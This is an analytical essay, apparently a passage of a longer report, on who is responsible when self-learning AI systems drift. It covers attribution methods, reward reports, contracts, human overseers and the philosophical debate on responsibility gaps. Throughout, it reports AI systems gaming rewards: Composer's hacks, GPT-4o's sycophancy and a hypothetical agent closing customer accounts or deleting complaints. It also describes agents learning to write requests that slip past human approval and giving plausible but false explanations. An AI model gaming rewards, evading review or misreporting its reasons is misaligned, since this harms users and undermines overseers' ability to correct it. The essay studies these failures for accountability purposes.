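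A model's weights alone are not enough to trace a change in its behavior. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in its coding product in spring 2026 to a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation.

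Nannini and colleagues argue that developers must save versions of everything that changes while an agent runs, including its memory, tools and governing rules, because they cannot tell drift from ordinary variation unless they can replay those states. The paper recommends regular snapshots, continuous comparison with the behaviour the developer originally assessed, and automatic alerts when the difference passes a set threshold. The claim about replay is slightly too strong, since ordinary logs can show that wrongful closures have doubled. But without the saved states, nobody can run the old and new versions on the same requests to find out whether the system or its users changed.

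Comparing a model's old and new checkpoints can provide strong evidence of drift. Suppose a developer runs one harmful request 1,000 times through last month's checkpoint and 1,000 times through today's, with everything else the same. If the harmful answer appears twice with the old weights and 300 times with the new ones, the change in weights made that answer more likely.

It is much harder to show what would have happened without one piece of feedback. For example, the music app might feature jazz on its front page whenever the chance of jazz passes 50 percent. One listener finishes a jazz track, which raises the chance from 49 to 51 percent. The app then shows jazz to everyone, thousands of people skip it, and the chance falls by 41 points to 10 percent. An engineer who removes the first listener's feedback and replays the rest of the log starts at 49, subtracts the same 41 points and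 gets 8, so the feedback seems to have raised the chance by 2 points. But without it the app would never have featured jazz or collected those skips, and the chance would have stayed at 49 percent, so the feedback actually lowered it by 39 points.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) gives a mathematical example with the same reversal and proves that replay cannot solve the problem in general, because it lacks information about the data the system would have collected if its history had been different. The exception is when the system affects later data only through its choice of actions, the developer knows the probability of each choice, and every relevant choice had some chance of occurring. Developers therefore have good reason to log the probability of each action as well as the action itself. The exception does not hold if users also respond to the system in ways the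 developer has not modelled.

### Which users' feedback caused the behaviour?

Data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Most methods assume a fixed dataset, but a learning loop keeps producing new data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which claims to be the first study of attribution for online reinforcement learning, therefore analyses only the most recent batch. Removing the records it identified as most harmful improved training. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the estimates across several rounds.

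Better training does not prove that a method has found the cause of a particular behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested this by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Early in training, a small language model received a bonus for some answers containing the nonsense word "QZXBT", and it learned to produce the word when a prompt contained "frobnitz". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random answers made no difference.

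Several attribution methods were then tested on finding the answers responsible, and they did more than four times as well as chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size, with no information about the planted behaviour, worked almost as well and sometimes better. The methods had identified when the model was learning, but not which answers within that period had taught it the word.

Nautiyal also scored answers individually, measuring how often a method ranked an answer with the behaviour above one without it. Guessing would score 50 percent. One method scored 49, 62 and 63 percent in three training runs with identical settings. When the model from the second run generated new answers, the score fell from 62 to 53 percent. A single test could therefore have suggested either that the method detected the behaviour or that it did little better than guessing.

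This was one small model with an artificial behaviour, and looking at individual words gave more consistent results. Real cases may be harder because the cause may not be concentrated in a few answers. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found that the cause of sycophancy was spread so widely through the preference data that filtering it out meant discarding much of the data. If a million people each push the model slightly towards flattery, no single user is responsible. Investigators can still remove all feedback of one type, such as thumbs-up ratings, retrain the model and compare the results.

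### Privacy limits the records

The records that would help most with tracing contain people's conversations. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls restricted its engineers' access to the interactions they needed to reproduce bugs. OpenAI runs its simulations only on conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, and it acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see such data. When OpenAI used 100,000 public conversations instead, its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private ones.

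Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish authority wants agents' memory to have strict retention periods and to support users' right to erasure. A developer that deletes a conversation may be unable to replay the update that used it, although the conversation's effect remains in the weights. If the developer keeps a hash, a short code calculated from the text, it can later check whether a copy is genuine, but it can't recover the text from the hash. Even in Nautiyal's laboratory work, the training logs held only hashes, so Nautiyal had to use newly generated answers to analyse individual responses.

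A developer can reduce the conflict by keeping checkpoints, reward code and totals for each type of feedback, while deleting the conversations on schedule. Those records can show how the reward function scored a type of behaviour, but not what a particular user did.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers update throughout a learning system's life. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people affected, the technical design, the tests and the maintenance plan. Developers explain why they chose the reward, which known failures they expect and what they will monitor besides the reward. They also name events that would require a review, and log what they changed and why. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents these reports as a complement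 to existing documents about datasets and models.

For Composer, such a report could have listed the editing rate as something to watch and required a review if it fell by a tenth. For GPT-4o, the log would have had an entry for the new reward based on users' ratings, with a space for what could go wrong. But the log records only changes that people make, and a system can drift for months under a reward that nobody has changed. The report therefore works only if someone measures the system's behaviour and acts on the result.

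Reward Reports have had little visible uptake. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the example reports themselves, on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot (with help from Meta's designers), the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. No commercial developer appears to publish Reward Reports for its own products. Cursor and OpenAI have disclosed some of the same information, but mostly in blog posts after something went wrong.

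### Failures that a careful developer could have caught

Cursor could have predicted both of Composer's hacks by listing each possible outcome beside its reward. Counting each checkpoint's invalid calls would have been an easy second check.

OpenAI could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy with a dedicated test, since its published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. OpenAI later described releasing the update as "the wrong call". A few employees could probably have exposed Tay's problem by trying to make the bot repeat insults.

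Some failures can be detected only with less obvious tests. The developer of a pricing program has to run it against copies of itself as well as fixed rivals. Chatbot testers have to pose as the most suggestible users, because a random sample of conversations could easily miss such people.

The increase in goblin mentions by OpenAI's models was harder to judge, because a word count could show the increase but not its cause or whether it mattered. A developer could also reasonably miss a harm that occurs once in a million uses, or one that appears only after users have adapted to the product. The developer would have much less excuse for leaving that harm in place after receiving complaints, or for having no earlier checkpoint to restore.

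## Who controls what a learning system does: the developer, the operator or the users?

A developer can catch a fault only if it can see what the system does and change how it learns. The developer may lose both abilities when a customer writes the reward, or when the learning happens inside a device on the customer's premises. The operator then has more control over the result, but rarely full control. To work out who could have prevented a harmful behaviour, it helps to divide control into eight powers: choosing the reward, choosing the update method, deciding which data to admit, setting limits, releasing each checkpoint, choosing the purpose and settings, monitoring the system, and stopping it.

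### Who holds each power

Cursor and Lyft run their own learning loops, so each company keeps most of these powers. Some cloud services let customers take over part of the loop. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced one such service in *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025). Customers pick the base model and define the reward, either as fixed rules or as the verdicts of an AI judge. They can train the model on stored logs of earlier requests. A customer that repeats this every week with fresh logs is running a learning loop.

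Tinker, a service from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, gives its customers more control. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, they also control the training algorithm, while the company's software schedules the work across processors and recovers from crashes.

A device that learns on site, such as the battery sensor in MathWorks' example, uses the developer's update rule to adjust to the conditions there. A company that retrains an open model downloads the weights and can do everything else itself.

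The table shows who would usually hold each power. "Supplier" means the company that provides the model or the training service. The device column is the least certain, because there are few public examples of such products.

| Power | Developer runs the loop | Operator trains a supplied model | Device learns on site | Third party retrains an open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Developer | Operator | Developer, before sale | Retrainer |
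| Update method | Developer | Supplier, or operator on a service like Tinker | Developer, before sale | Retrainer |
| Data admitted | Developer | Operator | Developer sets the filters, operator's site supplies the data | Retrainer |
| Limits | Developer; operator can restrict actions | Supplier limits the service, operator limits actions | Developer; operator can restrict use | Retrainer |
| Release of each checkpoint | Developer | Operator | Nobody, unless the developer built in an approval step | Retrainer |
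| Purpose and settings in use | Operator | Operator | Operator | Retrainer or its customer |
| Monitoring | Developer; operator sees only its own use | Operator; supplier may check for misuse | Operator; developer only if the device reports back | Retrainer and its customer |
| Power to stop | Both | Both | Operator; developer only with remote access | Retrainer or its customer |

One product can fit two columns: Cursor runs Composer's learning loop, but it first made Composer by retraining another company's open model.

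A supplier can also stop an operator from training its model further. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new training jobs. On 14 January, it will shut down GPT-4.1 along with the versions customers trained. Between those dates, a customer that discovers a learned fault can switch its model off or restrict it with outside software, but it can't use the service to retrain the model to correct the fault.

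### The developer's defence

A developer accused of causing drift can reasonably argue that it tested the version it released and that this version behaved well. It can add that the operator decided what the system was for, and that the operator's customers supplied the experience that changed it.

This defence fails when the developer runs the training loop, because the developer also released the version that replaced the one it tested. Users supplied the interactions the system learned from, but the developer decided how to score them. Composer's broken tool calls spread because Cursor had discarded the failed examples, a decision in which users had no say.

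The defence is much stronger when an operator trains a supplier's model, because the operator writes the reward, picks the data and deploys the model. But it still doesn't cover everything. Bach and colleagues found that training on harmless data can damage a model's safety. An insurer that trains a model to sort claims has no obvious reason to check whether it still refuses to write malware. The supplier is better placed to know about this side effect, so it should at least warn customers and offer them a test.

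The developer of a device that learns on site sells both a starting policy and a rule for changing it. If it tested only the starting policy, it left part of the product untested. It could have run sample devices for months on varied and difficult data before selling any. The developer has a stronger defence if the operator ignored the stated conditions, for instance by fitting a battery sensor beside a furnace when the manual ruled out such heat.

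The developer of an open model has the strongest case for saying it doesn't control what the model learns after release. Once another company has downloaded the weights, the developer can't see that company's training data, test its checkpoints or switch the model off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* makes people who use the lab's released weights, including modified versions, responsible for their own use. Such a policy lets the developer blame users for misuse, but doesn't give it a practical way to intervene. The developer is still answerable for what it knew about the model's faults when it published the weights, and for what it told people about them.

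### The operator's defence

The operator can reply that it cannot inspect the parameters, did not choose the learning method, and may not know when the system has changed.

Supplier contracts support much of this. OpenAI's services agreement (May 2025 version) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* both forbid customers to reverse-engineer the companies' services. OpenAI promises to notify customers of an update only if it "materially reduces the Services functionality". An update that made a model more flattering, as happened with GPT-4o, might not meet that condition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow changes "at any time, without notice".

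Even a customer that receives OpenAI's notice has only five business days to judge the update and decide whether to end the contract. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same deadline in OpenAI's January 2026 version. A firm that uses the system 100 times a day would use it about 500 times in that period, but it takes roughly 10,000 uses to confirm that a one-in-a-thousand fault has become twice as common.

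*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a supplier's knowledge may never reach the operator: companies keep what they know confidential, a company may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only when several companies' technologies interact. The paper adds that the human user of an AI agent sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means. For example, an agent asked to reduce a backlog of complaints might delete them, even though the operator didn't choose that method.

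An operator's inability to inspect the parameters matters less than it seems, because developers can't read billions of numbers either. The operator's bigger disadvantage is not having the reward code, the training records and the earlier checkpoints. It can still test the system's answers, and if the supplier discloses the model's output probabilities, a cheap test by Chauvin and colleagues can expose an unannounced update.

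When the developer runs the learning loop, the operator has a good defence against the charge that it caused the system's behaviour to drift. It would still struggle to defend giving the system unnecessary permissions or continuing to use it after complaints, because it controlled both decisions throughout.

When a device learns on site, its operator can fairly say that it chose neither the reward nor the method, though it may be the only party able to watch the device at work. An operator that wrote the reward can't use this defence for a behaviour the reward favoured. An operator that bought a retrained open model can complain to the retrainer, which had the powers the operator lacked.

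### When both defences are partly true

Suppose an online shop retrains a customer-service model supplied by a developer every week. The shop gives the model 1 point if the customer doesn't write again and 0 if they do. Some customers write again even after the model solves their problem, so solving a problem earns 0.8 points on average. Closing the customer's account earns 1 point, because the customer can then no longer write. Before any retraining, the model closes accounts in 0.1 percent of cases.

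The supplier's service applies a KL penalty with β = 0.1, measured from the previous week's model. If each week's training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of closing an account by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The closure rate then rises from 0.1 percent to 0.7 percent in the first week, 5 percent in the second and 29 percent in the third.

Either company could have prevented most of this. If the supplier had measured the penalty from the original model, the rate would have stopped at 0.7 percent. If the shop had scored a closed account at 0.8 too, training would not have pushed the rate up. The shop could also have required a manager to approve every closure.

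The shop had the better chance to foresee the problem, because it knew that locked-out customers can't write in. The supplier didn't know what the shop was rewarding, but it knew that its penalty allowed the model to move further every week. If the supplier never told the shop this, it shares the blame. By the third week, when more than a quarter of cases ended in a closed account, the shop had no excuse for leaving the model running.

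Reed and colleagues write that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, and that the businesses using the models may not know those limitations. They argue that regulators should divide responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, but that the regulated business using the AI should remain primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI to such businesses, funded the research, although the proposal would also give regulators more power over suppliers.

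Although knowledge was divided in the shop's case, someone held each kind of control, and the companies could have exchanged the missing facts in one email. Moral philosophers require more than this for control, but the table at least shows who could have acted differently.

### Users train the system without controlling it

Users supply much of the experience the system learns from, yet they have almost none of the powers in the table. They can stop using a product, but they can't see the reward, other people's feedback or the next checkpoint.

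Users may not know they are training anything when, for example, they skip a song to hear a different one. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's consumer terms, effective from January 2026, let the company use people's inputs and outputs to improve its services. A person could read those terms and still not know whether clicking thumbs-down will affect the answers other people receive later.

At work, the employer may decide whether what people type is used to train a model. Anthropic's standard commercial terms bar it from training models on customers' content, but its *Service Specific Terms* let a customer turn on a "Development Partner Mode" that permits this. The customer is the organisation, and its content includes whatever its staff and clients type. Likewise, a company can train a model on its stored AWS logs, including requests people wrote a year earlier.

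Users can be at fault, as were the people who deliberately tried to make Tay offensive. But in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users who taught a chatbot to encourage harmful habits were the same ones it then encouraged. Even when users taught a system its harmful behavior, the company that let it learn from their feedback could have filtered that feedback, so identifying the cause does little to settle who should have prevented the harm.

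### How contracts divide the risk

Companies can decide by contract which of them bears the cost, but this doesn't change who chose the reward. Model suppliers' standard terms put most of the risk of customer-trained models on the customer.

Thinking Machines Lab accepts "no responsibility or liability to you in connection with the creation" of models that customers fine-tune on its service, Tinker. This largely reflects who controls the training, since customers choose the reward, the data and the algorithm. Read literally, the clause would also cover a training run spoiled by a bug in Tinker's own software. Customers can download and keep some of the weights they have trained.

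Suppliers also use indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's costs if someone sues. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to indemnify business customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property. Those promises don't cover claims that a learned behaviour injured or cheated someone. They also exclude infringement claims that arise from a customer's own modifications. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, since replaced, were more explicit, excluding claims that arose from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI.

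Customers promise to cover certain claims in return, and some of these promises are wider than the providers' own. Thinking Machines Lab requires customers to cover claims arising from their "fine-tuning, development, access, or use of any Models". OpenAI's customers must cover claims related to the applications they build. Anthropic's customers must cover only claims related to the data they provide or to uses that break its rules.

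All three suppliers cap most other liability at about a year's fees, with a minimum of $100 at Thinking Machines Lab. If the shop paid its supplier $60,000 last year and a fault on the supplier's side cost the shop $2 million, such a cap would limit its recovery to 3 percent of the loss. If an injured customer sued the supplier instead, the shop's indemnity to the supplier, where it applied, would have no cap. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab exempt gross negligence, among other things, from their caps. For test versions of its services, Anthropic lowers its cap to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less.

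OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects", so a customer could complain if an update moved a model away from its documented behaviour. But documentation rarely lists everything a model shouldn't do, and the cap applies to this claim too.

These are standard terms, and an operator with enough bargaining power may negotiate better ones, such as notice of every update, time to test it, and the right to stay on the old version if the new one fails.

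Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that under the EU's new product liability directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand cannot use a contract clause against an injured person. The directive does not cover purely financial losses.

A person using an agent may have no one to claim those losses from. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of its agents are "responsible for transactions" made on their behalf and must raise any errors with their bank. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses themselves.

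### The human overseer and the "moral crumple zone"

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's use, blaming the person damages their reputation and protects the technology's.

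OpenAI's terms for agents require the user to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including clear instructions, suitable limits and a review of what the agent does. OpenAI adds: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf."

The user controls an agent's instructions and permissions, so the clause is fair if someone gives an agent a credit card and no spending limit. It is much less fair if an agent bought only what people asked for until an update made it spend more readily, because the user chose neither the reward nor the update. The clause treats both cases the same.

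The same problem can arise inside a company. Suppose an employee approves 200 of an agent's decisions a day, which leaves under two and a half minutes for each. If the agent's rate of serious mistakes doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the employee will see one about every two and a half days instead of every five. They would need about 50 working days to notice the change reliably, and an agent updated weekly would have changed ten times by then. The employee can stop individual bad decisions, but detecting drift requires totals that only the company can collect.

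Reviewers also tire. Reed and colleagues, who warn that reviewers may come to rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions, make the employer responsible for preventing this through training and procedures. Reviewers also cannot rely on the agent's own explanation, because it may sound plausible but not be the real reason for its decision.

Approving an agent's requests without checking them is more dangerous when the agent learns from the approvals. If the company uses approvals as a reward, an employee who approves a mistake also teaches the agent to repeat it. The agent can also learn which requests pass without questions and write more of them. The risk that reinforcement learning will lead agents to evade oversight is one of the main compliance problems that Nannini and colleagues list for companies selling agents in the EU. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which the legal scholar Melanie Fink has analysed,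 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and an approve button alone would not achieve that.

Some overseers deserve blame, such as a manager who has the complaint figures, the time to read them and the authority to switch the system off, but ignores the figures for a month. An employee who has only an approve button and a daily quota can be held responsible for careless approvals, but responsibility for the system's drift belongs to whoever chose the reward, released the update or set the quota.

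## Does losing control of a learning system excuse its developer?

A developer can admit that it chose the reward and released the update, yet insist that nobody could have known what the system would learn. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this is a good excuse and that the operator has one too. Philosophers have disagreed about this since, partly because "responsibility" can mean deserving blame, having to explain and repair the damage, or having to pay for it. Someone excused from blame may still have to do the other two.

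### Matthias's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine describes how it will behave. An operator who uses it as described has control of it and is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from the description, the manufacturer is responsible.
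3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
5. Society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", a class of harms for which it can fairly hold nobody responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

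Some accidents were nobody's fault even before machines could learn. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society simply bears the loss. Matthias's worry is that learning machines will make such cases common, and gives four examples:

- A Mars rover learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on what it learned on Mars.
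- A lift system that uses reinforcement learning leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money.
- A program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available tells healthy people that they have the disease.
- An imagined advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

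Matthias thinks society cannot give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. Society must therefore find moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

### How the programmer loses control

In Matthias's account, programmers lose control gradually. A traditional programmer writes and can inspect every line of code, and is responsible for every error. Expert systems, which draw conclusions from written rules, may apply those rules in an order the programmer doesn't know, but the programmer can still read and correct the rules. A neural network has weights in place of rules, so the programmer can find out what it has learned only by testing it.

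Reinforcement learning makes tests unreliable, because the weights keep changing after each one. The system also learns by trial and error, so its maker has to allow some errors. In genetic programming, where simulated evolution writes the software, the programmer no longer designs the solution's structure. An autonomous agent may also act where its maker cannot see it, so a fault can go unnoticed for a long time. With such agents, the programmer has become a "creator of software organisms" and has lost influence over the system to its surroundings, including its users.

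This describes modern learning systems well, but the third step of the argument needs more support. A developer who can't predict each action may still be able to predict what kind of action will become common. Suppose 1,000 people use the lifts and each waits 30 seconds. If the system makes 999 of them wait 28 seconds and one wait half an hour, the average falls to 29.8 seconds. A reward based on average waiting time therefore favours stranding the executive. The manufacturer could have worked this out on paper and set a maximum wait.

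Matthias anticipates part of this objection in a footnote. Matthias concedes there that the behaviour of such machines is statistically predictable, but adds that statistics cannot rule out errors and so do not settle who is responsible. Yet people often deserve blame for risks they knew only in general terms. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child can be blamed, even without knowing beforehand which child, if any, would step into the road.

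The cancer program is a weak example for another reason. Its designers deliberately made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. That may have been the right choice, but they can be asked to defend it.

### Blame, repair and compensation

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Separating three senses of the word shows how far the excuse reaches.

Blame has the strictest conditions. According to *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), a person deserves blame for a harm only if they can respond to moral reasons, caused the harm, and knew or should have known what they were doing. "Should have known" matters most here, because a developer that avoids the evidence cannot use its ignorance as an excuse.

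The duty to explain and repair can fall on people who did nothing wrong. Even a careful developer may be the only party able to find out what a system learned, restore an earlier checkpoint and warn other users.

The duty to compensate concerns who should bear the cost. It can depend on fault but doesn't have to. An insurer, for example, pays for accidents it had no part in. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, so victims could still be compensated even if all five steps were sound.

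### Tracing the fault to an earlier decision

A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still to blame for the crash, because they chose to drink and drive. Philosophers use the term tracing for following the blame for a harm back to an earlier decision that the person did control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply tracing to people they call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who may be far away when a machine causes harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough.

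Matthias accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning system without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate matter. Matthias adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The lack of a safer system could justify using a learning system, but it wouldn't justify leaving out a limit on waiting times.

A harder problem for tracing is that drivers know what drinking can lead to, but a developer may know only that its system will do something unexpected. If knowing that were enough for blame, anyone who released a learning system would be to blame for whatever it did, however careful they had been.

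Simpson and Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, propose limiting the blame. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, provided its makers reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as technology allows.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that there is no agreement yet on what counts as reasonable precautions for AI, and that engineers should not decide this alone. They point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors' professional opinion decide what counts as medical negligence. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't refute tracing. It means an outsider, such as a court or regulator, has to judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough.

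### A gap in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that what people lack is control, not responsibility. In a 2024 paper, they go further and call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They define such a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something a machine has done, but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so blame cannot be both fitting and impossible. Either the harm was an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or someone deserves blame for an earlier decision.

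The argument works against that definition, but Matthias could restate the worry without contradiction by saying that learning machines will cause more harms that are nobody's fault, and that this is bad for the victims. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can reply that this is bad because of the danger. They compare the drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. Both accidents may be equally terrible, but only the drunk driver exposed people to an unacceptable risk.

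They say that a machine has a "control gap" when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. Its enablers then have a duty to close the gap, even if nobody has been hurt yet. They can do this by giving people effective means to intervene, adding safety barriers or restricting where the machine operates. (A fourth option, turning the machine into a moral agent, is not available today.)

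This account suits self-learning systems because control comes in degrees and can change after release. An update can create a control gap in a system that had none at launch. The theory doesn't set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk, though Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that the standard may be stricter for machines than for people.

### Are existing practices enough?

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that existing moral practices are adequate for autonomous machines. People hold each other to account partly by imposing sanctions and correcting bad habits, and Tigard thinks they can do something similar with AI systems. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017) also argue that everyday ideas of responsibility are robust enough for such technology.

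With reinforcement learning, the developer can correct a harmful behaviour by penalising it, but this gives the victim neither a reason nor an apology. Someone must also notice the behaviour and change the reward. So ordinary practices may well be enough, but they depend on the people who run the system, who can fail to act.

*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) relates part of this dispute to older disagreements about how much attitudes such as resentment and gratitude matter to responsibility. Someone who thinks blame is mainly a way of improving future behaviour will find it easier to blame a machine than someone who thinks blame expresses resentment at ill will.

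### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both Matthias and the critics who dismiss the gap make the problem too simple. They distinguish four gaps:

- A culpability gap exists when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Large organisations produced such gaps long before AI, because many people each contributed a little.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor who relies on an opaque program, for instance, may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
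- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote its software.
- An active responsibility gap exists when people don't recognise, or can't fulfil, their duty to prevent harm in the first place.

No single remedy will close all four gaps. A compensation fund would pay victims but might leave engineers no more careful than before. A readable explanation of a harmful decision could come too late to prevent the harm. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap but accepts gaps in accountability and active responsibility. Those gaps can therefore remain even if tracing always leads to someone who is to blame.

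Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control". The system must respond to the reasons of the people it should serve, and at least one person must understand both its limits and their own responsibility for it. They warn that some learning systems may not qualify, because they can reprogram themselves in ways that no longer reflect those reasons. To meet these conditions, a developer would have to keep checking an approved system as it learned, or stop it from learning.

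### Answering for harm without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener claims that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. The argument starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control.

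Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, whether or not they were careless. Suppose Carol writes software for a self-driving car that sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for clear weather and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fits tyres with less grip on wet roads. Together, these decisions cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. On this view, Carol and Dan must each answer in full, so neither developer nor operator can escape responsibility by blaming the other.

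Under this test, many people who influence a learning system are still not responsible for what it does. A listener who skips a song may slightly change what a music app plays to others, but has no particular obligation to guard against the results.

When many people must answer for a harm, the victim may receive a short statement from each and no repair. Kiener accepts that having so many answerable people is hard to manage, and suggests that those with greater responsibility have a stronger duty to answer and may be the right people to ask first. In a later book, Kiener (2025) also explores how people might create new obligations for themselves by "taking responsibility".

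Trystan Goetze, in *Mind the Gap* (2022), likewise argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for what their systems do, even when they aren't to blame, because they are "morally entangled" with those systems. Taking responsibility can include explaining what happened, apologizing and helping with repairs. A developer can have these duties without having been careless, so Goetze's argument doesn't refute Matthias's point about blame.

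### Could a gap be welcome?

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are worth having. Some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone, and the person who chooses carries a heavy burden. Letting a machine choose could spare people that burden. For example, a hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it might prefer that no doctor had to pick.

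Danaher's argument is plausible for choices that remain painful however well people make them. Even then, the hospital would have to justify its selection rule and its decision to use the machine. The argument doesn't apply to a company whose system has learned a bad habit, because correcting the habit wouldn't have required a tragic choice.

### Following the layers of intention

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) looks for responsibility in the decisions that produced the system, which it divides into five layers: choosing the objective, training the model, deploying it, instructing it, and monitoring it in use. At each layer, a person's responsibility depends on how specifically they intended the result and how far they could foresee that kind of harm.

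Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker of a fair die sets the odds without choosing which number comes up. Similarly, a developer who never intended a particular answer can be responsible for making a class of answers likely. Using another model to supply the reward doesn't remove that responsibility, since people chose that arrangement too. In Hilbert's view, the responsibility would end only if a system replaced its objective with goals not derived from any human input, which no existing system can do.

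This is a good reply to a developer who says "the system taught itself". But intention matters less than the title suggests. Cursor deliberately discarded failed tool calls from Composer's training data, but did not intend to encourage more of them. Whether it deserves blame depends on whether it should have foreseen that result, so the difficult cases depend on foresight and reasonable care.

The die also needs changing to fit a self-learning system, whose odds shift after every update. A warning that was accurate at launch may be wrong a month later, which makes the layer of continuing care much more important. Hilbert's summary table assigns that layer to users and operators, although elsewhere the paper also expects AI companies to respond to harm after release. When the developer runs the learning loop, much of that care has to come from the developer. (Hilbert has given expert testimony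 in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.)

### A harmful habit that monitoring would have caught

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI assistant to answer questions about deliveries and medicines. The developer runs the learning loop, updates the model every week, and adds a reward for short answers about deliveries. The reward also leads the model to shorten its answers about medicines, and it more often leaves out warnings not to drink alcohol with certain drugs, which nobody foresaw. At launch, the warning is missing from 1 percent of the answers that need it. That rate doubles every two weeks, reaching 16 percent after eight weeks.

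A weekly check of 200 such answers would have found about 2 missing warnings at launch, 8 in week four and 32 in week eight. An alarm set at 7 would rarely have gone off at the launch rate, but probably would have by week four. The developer ran no such check. One customer fell ill after a missing warning in week one, and another after a missing warning in week eight.

Matthias's excuse applies to the first customer's illness. The developer could not have predicted the habit, and a week of monitoring would not have revealed it. At that point, about seven in ten of the missing warnings would have been missing even without any learning.

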